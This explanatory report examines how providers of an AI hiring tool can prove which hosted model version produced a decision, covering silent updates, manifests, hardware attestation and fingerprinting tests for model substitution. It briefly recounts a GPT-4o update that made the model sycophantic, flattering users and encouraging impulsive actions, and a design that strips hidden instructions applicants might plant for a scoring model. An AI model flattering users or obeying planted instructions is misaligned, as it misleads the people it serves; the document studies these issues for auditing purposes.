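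Five specialists in AI ethics rated 37 of the 250 requirements that the tool TERE4AI produced for two systems, and found nearly all correct, complete, clear and specific. They were less sure about some of the links the tool drew between requirements and broader ethical principles. It had linked the duty to write technical documentation to human oversight, and the objection was that "creating a technical dossier alone does not operationally enable or assign human oversight".

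Claude Opus 5.5 then rated the same 37 requirements. It agreed with the specialists' majority every time on correctness and completeness, but a program that gave every requirement a high score would have done the same. On clarity, the specialists had found two requirements unclear, and the model rated both as clear. It agreed with the specialists on 31 requirements, while that program would have agreed on 35.

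The specialists' alpha for correctness was −0.13, even though pairs of them agreed 91% of the time on whether a requirement deserved a high score. One gave every requirement a 5 and two gave mostly 4s, so almost all the variation in their scores came from personal habits rather than differences between the requirements. Alpha can then fall below zero without any serious disagreement. The study suggests that TERE4AI can write sensible requirements, but the sample contained almost no bad ones, so it can't show whether current models are better at finding faults.

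*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines the inputs, outputs and legal coverage of existing checking tools. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search public sources and vote on how complete the documentation was for 50 models, for less than $3 in total. At that price, a provider could check its dossier after every change. However, a majority vote offers little protection if all three models overestimate completeness.

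The CV company could test a model reviewer much as it tested its recruiters, by planting errors. It might remove the time allowed for each CV from the oversight record in one copy of the dossier, and change the threshold in a test report from 60 to 70 in another. It would count how many errors the model finds. It should also include some unaltered copies, because otherwise a model that reports a fault in every document would get a perfect score.

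## What measurements of running services show about version matching

A lawyer or a language model reviewing the CV company's dossier can spot a threshold of 60 on one page and 70 on another, but cannot tell from the text whether the host has changed the model since the company tested it. Two studies from 2026 used evidence from outside the documents. Abraham and Bucknall scored what model developers disclose about changes after release. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) recorded how one developer's serving set-up varied over two months.

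### What nine developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a publicly undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience. New model weights or a new safety classifier in front of the old weights can be a silent update.

They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions covered topics such as version names, change logs and the retirement of old models. They took their evidence from public documents, terms of service and the ordinary API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. The table gives the results that matter most for a dossier.

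| What an outsider could find | Developers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of snapshots that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of the snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the model answering is the one evaluated | 0 |

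Anthropic earned the partial credit. It says it ran the evaluations in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card on the final released snapshot. Some of the figures for dangerous capabilities, though, are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the worst case is sensible for judging danger, but those figures don't describe the model customers use.

The last row is zero because the test is demanding. When an API returns a dated model name, the customer can only rely on the developer's claim that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones used in the published evaluation. These developers publish many safety results, so the zero does not show that they skip evaluations.

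Change logs do little to fill the gap. Eight of the nine developers keep one, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in how existing models behave, and two flag changes relevant to safety. If the CV company subscribed to its host's release notes, it would learn about new models and prices but could easily miss a change in the model it already uses.

Seven of the developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Trying out the chatbot therefore would not show whether the documented and deployed versions match either.

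Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven services that host models from several developers, and found that the same model name can refer to different products. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's API does not. If the CV company moved from OpenAI's API to Azure, the filter might block the CV of a counsellor who works with abuse victims, even though the model was the same. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power, which can alter its answers. Of the seven services, only Together AI publishes the precision for each model.

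Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An auditor who recorded the hash during a test could later check that the deployed files were identical. At least one commercial service therefore already lets auditors match the deployed version to the one they tested, although a developer that keeps its weights secret might be less willing to do so.

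One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody else scored the developers independently, so the agreement between scorers is unknown. The zeros are probably more reliable than the totals, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each zero.

A bigger limit is that the scores cover only public information. A developer with a low score may keep a perfect internal record of every snapshot, classifier and prompt. A regulator with legal powers could demand that record, and a large customer might obtain parts of it by contract. The study is good evidence that the CV company can't get proof from public sources, but it doesn't show what the host could produce if ordered to.

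Contract terms can also restrict outside testing. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict use for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. A ban on building rival models probably poses little risk to a company checking its own hiring software, but an independent auditor who wants to publish a comparison of several models has more reason to consult a lawyer first.

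### An auditor and the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI had the highest total, 23 points, and its GPT-5 system card is among the most detailed documents in the sample. It is forty pages long and includes scores for how often several variants of the model avoided unsafe answers in each category of harm.

Suppose the CV company had built version 2.3 on GPT-5 and attached this card to its dossier. The auditor finds the name of a dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, in the company's logs, but the card reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. According to Abraham and Bucknall, these labels refer to deployments that change over time, and the card does not specify which dated snapshot corresponds to either. The auditor might guess from the release date, but she can't confirm it from the card or the API.

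She also can't establish which revision of OpenAI's usage policies was in force for the system OpenAI tested. Those policies apply to the whole service, and none of the nine developers ties its content policy to particular model versions.

A mismatch between the card and the snapshot does limited damage for a hiring tool, because the card's scores concern harmful content and wouldn't show how the model treats career gaps even if the two matched perfectly. The company's own 400 pairs of CVs are much better evidence on that, because the company knows which model name it called and when. The company should file the card as background on the model family and not cite its figures as test results for version 2.3.

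### One name, ten releases

Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months. If a dossier identified the model only by that alias, the name would have stayed correct throughout, but the test results could have been nine releases out of date.

DeepSeek did record these changes publicly, so a customer who knew the date of a decision could often work out which model had made it. DeepSeek (2026) announced in its Chinese change log in April 2026 that `deepseek-chat` now pointed to V4-Flash and that the name would stop working on 24 July. Customers who read the log had three months to switch to a name with a version number.

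However, a version number doesn't always identify a fixed model. According to DeepSeek's log, a later release, V4-Flash-0731, has the same architecture and size as the April preview but new post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a model answers. DeepSeek upgraded only the API, not the models in its app or on its website. A recruiter who tried the same CV in the app before and after the release would have seen no effect from the upgrade, but the CV company's scores could have changed.

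In August, DeepSeek (2026) announced the finished version of V4-Pro and said "Model names remain unchanged". The name `deepseek-v4-pro` therefore referred to a preview in April and to the finished model after August. By November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) was using the name `deepseek-flash`, which has no version number. A name with a version number but no date can mean a fixed release at Anthropic but a product line at DeepSeek.

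### A code for the serving set-up

Responses from OpenAI's older Chat Completions API can include `system_fingerprint`, a short code that is more precise than a model name. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for openai.types.chat.chat_completion*, a copy of part of OpenAI's software library, describes it as representing "the backend configuration that the model runs with". Customers can use it to notice changes that "might impact determinism", meaning whether the same request produces the same answer each time.

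Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this code could identify a system. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they sent requests to six OpenAI model names (two aliases and four dated snapshots). Each measurement was a burst of 100 requests with the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed (a number that controls the random choices). They sent all requests from one account and one internet address in the United States. They collected 11,600 codes for each name, 69,600 in all.

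| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

Because nothing changed on the customer's side, the variation must come from OpenAI's side. The cause could be the hardware, the serving software, the settings between the request and the model, or the weights. An outsider can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish the exact meaning of the code.

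The code is therefore a poor warning signal. If the CV company had used the snapshot with the fewest codes and recorded the most common one in its test report, about 81% of requests over those two months would have returned a different code, too many mismatches for an engineer to keep investigating.

The overlaps between names are more informative than the counts. The alias `gpt-4o` and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 codes, 94% of those seen for the snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The alias `gpt-4.1` shared 156 codes with its snapshot, but 67 others appeared only under the alias. If both names led to the same model throughout, those 67 codes reflect server differences or chance in sampling. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name. A whole set of codes may therefore help tell models apart, although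 a change from one code to another reveals very little.

Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes but did not report whether the answers changed with them. A host can move a request to another machine without changing a CV's score. Ristea and Mavroudis treat this variation as noise that any test that checks a model's identity from its answers (*behavioural fingerprinting*) must tolerate.

Their formal definition sets a standard that the counts alone can't settle. They write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the configuration that a name *i* reaches in circumstances *c*, such as a particular time, country and account. The name is stable over a range of circumstances *C* if

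*r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*,

and it fails if it leads to "more than one materially different configuration". The survey establishes that the code is no use as a stable reference. It does not establish that the four dated snapshots failed, since 37 or 163 codes could all belong to set-ups that differ in no way that matters to a customer.

By this definition, the 6% failure rate in the career-gap record can be correct for the configuration the company tested in December 2027 but not apply to employers who use version 2.3 in March 2028, if the hosted model's name refers to a different configuration by then. Repeating the December test more carefully would not have prevented this mismatch.

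OpenAI has marked the code as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface doesn't return it. A provider starting a dossier now can record the code where it is available but shouldn't rely on it.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

A model's behaviour, as well as the servers that run it, can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents one such incident. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

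OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had covered the previous model, the updated model, and the updated model with a different prompt. A conversation dated 28 April could have come from either model, so the name and date would not identify the configuration.

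OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes gave too little information. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to an overemphasis on short-term feedback. In the later account, it added that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check, though it called this an early assessment.

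The update had also done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. Customers who rely on a host to check its own updates are protected only against problems the host has thought to test for, and a firm that serves hundreds of millions of people is unlikely to have thought of CVs that list jobs by skill. A model trained to please might, for instance, score boastful CVs more generously, and the host's test results could still look fine.

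OpenAI's account is strong evidence for the sequence of events, because companies have little reason to invent failures of this kind. It is weaker evidence about the CV company's position, because OpenAI was describing ChatGPT, where it chooses the model, and did not report any change to the dated snapshots that business customers can call. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. That is true of researchers who had tested ChatGPT, but those who had tested a dated snapshot had better reason to think their results still held.

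One incident also can't show how often such changes happen. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024, so changing the model under the same name was routine. People noticed this update because the flattery was obvious. A change that lowered the scores of second-language applicants by two points would probably go unnoticed, because each applicant sees at most one result.

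### Grok and the missing version

In late December 2025, reports emerged that people could use xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem, and that this effectively broke the audit trail.

Public statements about the fix support the first part of that argument. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes a 14 January 2026 announcement in which the social network X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X had also blocked users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal, and limited image tools to paying subscribers. The quoted passages describe filters and access rules but don't name a model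 version. Gizmodo reported that the rules also differed between tagging the Grok account in a post and opening the Grok tab. The name "Grok" therefore covered several configurations, and which one a person reached depended on their country, their subscription and the part of X they were using.

The second part of the argument goes further than the evidence. Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on 12 January. By early February it had sent X legally binding requests for information and said it couldn't give a running commentary on a live case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated in October, reports that officials have analysed an extensive amount of information, but still refers only to "a Grok model on X". Officials may know exactly which version was responsible without having told the public,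 so Ofcom's silence doesn't show that the record is missing.

Grok is also an imperfect example of a mismatch between documents and a deployed version, because X may never have documented it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered all three variants of Grok, because each is either part of X or closely related to it. The European Commission has not yet decided this. Its investigation, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), covers whether X should have sent it a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them.

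The variants matter legally as well as technically. Ofcom can investigate images shared on X, but in February it said it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images, because of how the UK's Online Safety Act treats chatbots. An official who wrote only "Grok" in the file could not have worked out which rules applied.

Both incidents came to light because the harm was visible and many users complained. They prove that a system's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, but such cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody collects the updates that went unnoticed or did no harm.

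### When the company's own files are in order

Suppose the CV company did everything it could. It kept a hash of the prompt, the index and the filter, saved the dossier whenever one of them changed, and recorded the model name the host returned with each score. When the authority arrives in December 2028, the company can prove which prompt and threshold it used for the applicant who scored 57 in March. It has much weaker evidence about the host, as the table shows for four kinds of change.

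| Change at the host | What the company might notice | What it does to the dossier |
|---|---|---|
| The host points an alias to a new snapshot | An entry in the host's change log; the same name in its own settings | The test results describe an earlier model |
| The host retrains a model and keeps its versioned name | A release announcement | The test results describe an earlier model, although the version number looks right |
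| The host adds or alters a safety classifier | Perhaps nothing, unless requests start to fail | Results may no longer hold for CVs that the classifier affects |
| The host moves requests to other hardware or software | A different code, if the host supplies one | Often no practical effect, but scores close to 60 may move |

Even if the host keeps its promise, a fixed snapshot guards only against the first two changes, so the career-gap record lists the host's serving software as unknown. This entry is more accurate than a version number that implies the company has checked, although "unknown" may look like an admission of poor work.

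Even a small change in scores can matter because a threshold determines who is shortlisted. If 300 of an employer's 20,000 applicants score exactly 60, the lowest passing score, an update that lowers every score by one point removes all 300 from the shortlist. The average barely moves and the ranking stays the same, so the host could reasonably call the difference minor. The company would have made no edit of its own that explains the shorter list.

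An auditor should read each test result together with the date of the test and the company's reason for believing that the host has changed nothing since. A company has a fair, though limited, reason if it calls a dated snapshot of the model and the host has committed in writing not to change the weights. It is not a fair reason that the company hasn't changed its own software, because that would still be true if the host had replaced the model.

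The applicant's case gets harder with time, because by December the host may have retired the snapshot that scored her CV, and the company couldn't then rerun it there. Another host might still offer the model. For example, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A rerun on the second host would be useful, but if the CV now scored 61, the company could not be sure whether the March score was low by chance or the two hosts ran the model differently.

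## Technical methods for tying a dossier to the deployed version

When the authority investigates in December 2028, the label "version 2.3" refers to both the prompt used to score the applicant in March and the one the company wrote in July. The company could have told them apart by keeping a *manifest*, which lists each component of a configuration with its version or hash.

### A manifest for version 2.3

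Suppose that every night the company's software compares the running system with the manifest in the dossier. The table shows the result for the night after the prompt change. The hashes are invented and cut to eight characters.

| Component | Dossier, edition of 3 July 2028 | Running on 12 July 2028 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Dated snapshot name | Same name in the host's replies | Match, but only on the host's assertion |
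| System prompt | `9c41d7e2` | `e07b35fa` | No match |
| Retrieval index | `51fa08c3` | `51fa08c3` | Match |
| Name filter | `b82e694d` | `b82e694d` | Match |
| Score threshold | 60 | 60 | Match |
| Settings file | `3d70a1f6` | `3d70a1f6` | Match |

Comparing the hashes reveals the new prompt even if the engineers thought the edit too small to mention. Correcting "recieve" changes the hash as completely as rewriting the scoring rules, so the comparison doesn't show how large the edit was. Nobody can recover the wording from a hash, so the company also has to keep the prompt file.

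A hash also changes with details that don't matter, such as how a file marks the end of a line. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) therefore recommends that the record state exactly which data went into each hash and in what format. Otherwise an inspector could hash the right prompt and get a result that doesn't match the record.

The company can't hash the host's weights, so the manifest should label the model name as the host's assertion. The host could also be mistaken. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

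Such lists are called *bills of materials*, and standard formats for them already exist. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a template in one of these formats, CycloneDX, with a program that predicts cancer risk as its example. The template lists the application and its model, each with a version and a hash, along with the training data, the hardware and the numerical precision. The company would need to add entries for its prompt and index. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) present a tool that automatically generates an inventory in another format, SPDX 3.0, and note that such tools are still scarce.

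### From a decision back to the dossier

The manifest is a file too, so the company can hash it and write the hash into every log entry. Suppose the applicant's entry for March reads "score 57, manifest `7a1c90be`". The inspector searches the saved editions of the dossier for that hash and finds the one with the old prompt, its test results and the career-gap record as it stood then. If the company had been trying out a new prompt on one CV in ten, the hash would also show which prompt the applicant got.

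This works only if the software calculates the identifier from the components it has loaded. If it copied the identifier from a settings file, an engineer could change the prompt and forget to update the file, and the log entries could be wrong for months.

The inspector also needs to know that the company didn't write the March manifest in December. An outside timestamping service can confirm this cheaply. On the day of each change, the company sends the service the manifest's hash, which doesn't reveal the prompt, and gets back a signed date.

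Each new job description added to a retrieval index produces a new manifest, and a busy employer could generate hundreds in a year. The company doesn't have to repeat every test each time, but it should decide in advance which kinds of addition require a new test.

### When a claim is bound to a system

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the manifest's purpose. As before, *r*(*i*) is the configuration that an identifier *i* leads to. A claim about the system is *bound* if its identifier is stable in all the circumstances in which people will rely on the claim, and if *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥. The symbol ⊥ means that the identifier leads nowhere, for example because a host has withdrawn the model.

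Since July, "version 2.3" has referred to two configurations, so the claim that version 2.3 has a 6% failure rate for career gaps is unbound for 2028 as a whole. Nobody has shown the claim to be false, but an auditor can't tell from the name which configuration it describes.

If the company replaces "version 2.3" with "manifest `7a1c90be`", the claim is tied to exact content only for the company's own files. Ristea and Mavroudis compare identifiers in Git, a version-control system. A branch name is expected to move as work continues, a tag stays fixed by convention, and a commit hash is determined by the content it identifies. "Version 2.3" has been behaving like a branch, the host's snapshot name is like a tag, and only the hashes of the company's own files are like commit hashes. The claim as a whole therefore still depends on the host keeping its promise about the snapshot.

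### Attestation, step by step

*Attestation*, a signed statement from protected hardware about which software and model it is running, could replace that promise with evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret so applicants can't tailor their applications to it, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the model and rubric it had declared. The design relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that the machine's operating system can't read or alter.

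1. The agency publishes a signed *reference manifest* with hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. It puts this in a public log that permits additions but no edits.
2. The protected environment starts up and hashes what it has loaded. The processor signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and includes a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
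3. An independent verifier checks the signature, the random number and the match with the reference manifest.
4. Outside the protected environment, ordinary software hashes the original application. It then strips out hidden text and other places where an applicant could hide instructions to the model, keeps a record of anything suspicious, and hashes the cleaned version.
5. Inside the environment, the model scores the cleaned application. The environment signs a bundle that contains the score, the time, and hashes of the application, the full input and the output.
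6. The bundle goes into a log in which any later edit would be detectable. A human panel reads the output and makes the funding decision.

In the CV system, the host would have to run the protected environment. The company sends its prompt with each request, so the hash of the full input would cover both the prompt and the CV. An inspector with the March bundle could confirm which model produced the score of 57 and that nobody altered it afterwards. There would also be a hash of the host's serving software, which the career-gap record lists as unknown.

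Bicakci cautions that attestation shows that the approved model processed the unaltered input but provides no evidence that the model judged it well. If the model marks candidates down for career gaps, the hardware will still sign the unfair scores.

To rely on this evidence, inspectors must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, the verification service, and whoever keeps the reference manifest. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the manifest, since an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that manufacturers design these environments to resist attacks by software, not by someone with physical access to the machine. A company that hosts a model in its own data centre has that access, and the inspector is trying to check that company's claim.

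The computing overhead looks modest. The survey reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Bicakci presents a design without measurements and advises agencies to measure the overhead in their own setting. Engineering is probably the bigger burden. Ristea and Mavroudis write that systems for managing keys at commercial scale don't yet exist for AI, though Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that already runs a language model this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research before regulators could depend on it.

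Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, because they prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. Bicakci considers them far too slow for routine use with large language models. Both approaches need the host's cooperation, which a small customer can't compel.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires less of the host, which doesn't have to open its servers or logs. With access to the genuine models during set-up, an auditor secretly assigns each one a set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning. The host must switch on the add-on whenever it produces a summary, and the auditor then only has to count the words in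 the published summaries. The method reliably detected swaps between model families and sizes, but failed when someone heavily rewrote the summaries. It verifies only the summary, not the accompanying answer. Because it defines a model by family and size, it also isn't designed to detect a new snapshot of the same model, which is the change the CV company has most reason to fear.

### Fingerprinting as a statistical test

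Behavioural fingerprinting needs no cooperation at all. The company records a model's answers to a set of questions, asks them again later and tests whether the answers still come from the same model. Chauvin and colleagues state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

- H₀: the model is the same as before
- H₁: the model has changed.

A *false alarm* occurs when the test rejects H₀ although nothing has changed, and a *miss* occurs when it accepts H₀ although something has. A good test keeps the sum of their probabilities low and costs little to run.

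Chauvin and colleagues' method looks for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. With randomness at its lowest setting, most prompts always produce the same first word, even after a small change to the model. When two words are nearly tied, even a tiny change can switch which one the model produces. To find such prompts, the method sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tried. The method matched the accuracy of tests that need the model's internal probabilities, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest test that uses only the answers. They also tried it on 131 live endpoints from 34 providers.

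The CV company could apply the same method to CVs that score 59 in about half their runs and 60 in the rest, since these are nearly tied in the same way. A set of fifty would give early warning of changes that affect who gets shortlisted. Random prompts are more sensitive, but the changes they detect might not affect how CVs are scored.

If the company runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changes. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm would cut that to about one every eight years. But if a single test detects a certain small change 80% of the time, requiring both tests to detect it lowers that rate to 64%.

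*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for hosts that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own computer and measures how unlikely each of the host's answers would be from that model. After adjusting for ordinary differences in settings, the auditor counts the answers that remain highly unlikely. On 26 endpoints that the researchers treated as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the substitute and the settings, but was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases.

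The 0% detection rate was for an older release of the advertised model, running on its developer's own platform. When another provider ran the same release, the audit detected it 69% of the time. Each audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the CV company couldn't use this method if those weights were secret.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that two differently built systems can give identical answers with identical probabilities. One might have new weights, while the other has the old weights and a hidden layer that steers its word choice. They can't be told apart from their answers, however many are collected. If the company's manifest shows that none of its own components has changed, the cause is probably at the host.

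A host determined to hide a change could defeat a test based on answers alone. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend publishing some test questions so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest private and changing them regularly. Even with these precautions, they regard fingerprinting as a way to notice unannounced changes, and attestation as the stronger choice when the host has a reason to hide one.

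### Allowing for authorised changes

A host can also make legitimate changes to a model's settings without replacing the model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in coding agents, whose providers may switch a reasoning mode on or off, add a system prompt or run an official low-precision copy of the model. Earlier fingerprinting tests compare the service with a single reference configuration, so they flag these changes as fraud. Three of the six tests that Lu and colleagues tried flagged an honest provider in every audit after it turned reasoning off.

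With a single reference configuration, more data makes honest providers fail audits more often. When Lu and colleagues tried this with their own evidence, honest providers of openly available models failed 23.7% of audits on average, and 37.0% with four times as many tasks. The extra data made the test better at detecting that something had changed, but the providers were allowed to make those changes.

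CertClaim makes the permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor lists them, usually six to nine, and records how the genuine model behaves in each. It then collects several kinds of evidence from the service, such as how the agent approaches a task and which words it chooses. The provider passes if at least one permitted configuration is consistent with all the evidence. A substitute fails if its approach to the task fits one configuration but its word choice fits only another.

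Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. The table compares CertClaim with the six earlier tests. AUC is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen substitute as more suspicious than a randomly chosen service running the claimed model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | CertClaim | Earlier tests |
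|---|---|---|
| Settings with an acceptable false-accusation rate | 18 of 18 | At most 12 of 18 |
| Average AUC | 0.992 | Below 0.77 |
| AUC for merged models | 0.877 | At most 0.728 |

"Acceptable" is slightly generous, because a setting counted if its data were statistically compatible with the 5% target, and in one setting the observed rate was 7.1%. The methods are weakest on merged models, which blend the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative. For one model, Devstral, no method could reliably detect the relative when it made up a quarter or less of the blend.

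Lu and colleagues prove that some misses are unavoidable. If a test may falsely accuse honest providers at most 5% of the time, its chance of catching a substitute is at most 5% plus the statistical distance between the substitute's answers and those of the closest permitted configuration. Adding permitted configurations can lower this limit but cannot raise it. A provider who negotiates a long list of permitted settings can therefore make substitutes harder to detect, much as a vague Annex IV entry on planned changes leaves an auditor little to check.

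One limit on what the CV company could do with CertClaim is that, for models with secret weights, the auditor takes its reference for honest behaviour from the developer's own service. That works for checking a reseller. But if the developer hosts the model and changed it before the auditor took the reference, the auditor has nothing independent to compare it with.

The test also checks less than the dossier covers. CertClaim accepts a service that turns reasoning off because the model is still the same, but this change could easily move a CV's score from 61 to 57. The company should list only configurations in which it has run its own CV tests.

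### When the model no longer exists

A company may have to keep a dossier after the model it describes has been retired. Ku and Siddiqui examined 22 retired models from three providers and found a median lifespan of 16.45 months and a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months. If the CV company's snapshot were released in January 2028 and lasted the median time, the host would retire it in May 2029, but the company must keep the dossier available until 2038. The true median is probably somewhat longer, because the sample excludes models still in service.

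The obvious substitute is the model the host recommends as a replacement. Ku and Siddiqui tested this substitution with existing data on 50 cases that a model had to approve or decline. Moving from Llama 3.3 70B to the recommended GPT-OSS 120B reversed 19 of the 50 decisions (38%; 95% interval 26% to 52%), 18 of them from approval to refusal. When the same model got the same case three times, its decision varied in only about 2% of cases.

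The comparison used data that already existed, and the two models had run with different length limits and reasoning settings, so some of the 38% may come from those differences. Even so, the result means that an auditor can't rely on the replacement to judge the March model. If the replacement gives the applicant a 63, that isn't evidence that the March model treated her unfairly.

The table compares what the company could keep instead, and what an inspector could learn from it in 2033.

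| What survives | What an inspector can find out | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log, manifest and the files it lists | Which configuration produced the score | Can't show how a different CV would have scored |
| Raw results of comparisons run in 2028 | How career gaps, or any other feature tested then, affected scores | Covers only questions someone thought to ask |
| The model in *escrow*, with an outside custodian | How the old model scores any CV | The host must agree, and the custodian needs the old serving software too |
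| A model with openly available weights | The same, without the host's permission | The company must have built on such a model from the start |

Stored comparisons are the most practical remedy for a small company. Whenever a CV with a career gap scores between 50 and 59, the software could immediately score a copy without the gap and save both results. This takes one more request per CV and keeps the comparison that the applicant's lawyer would ask for five years later. The recruiter would also know straight away which CVs to read first. When the host announces a retirement date for the model, the company can use the remaining months to rerun the CVs behind any open complaints.

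The company shouldn't rely on its saved explanations. In the data that Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed, the wording of the Llama models' stated reasons changed between identical runs in 40 of 100 combinations of model and case, and in 38 of those 40 the decision stayed the same. Different wording can mean the same thing, but a single saved explanation is weak evidence of why an applicant got 57.

When a hosted model's weights are secret, escrow is the only remedy that makes it possible to answer questions nobody foresaw. It is also the hardest to arrange, because the weights are among the host's most valuable secrets. Some hosts keep the weights of retired models themselves. According to Ku and Siddiqui, Anthropic preserves them for the long term, although customers can no longer use the models. A contract could provide for supervised access to such a copy if an authority opens a case. Ku and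 Siddiqui suggest recording whether the model is available, in escrow, due for retirement or gone, and specifying the actual arrangement for any claimed escrow.

### Deciding when to update the documents

Even with a complete manifest, someone has to decide which changes matter. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for model providers:

- A **capability trigger** applies when a model's results on a set of benchmarks move past a set limit, when it starts refusing noticeably more or fewer requests on a fixed safety test, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then evaluate the model again in full.
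- A **drift trigger** applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The provider must update the documentation.
- A **component trigger** applies when the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the retrieval system or the routing of requests. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

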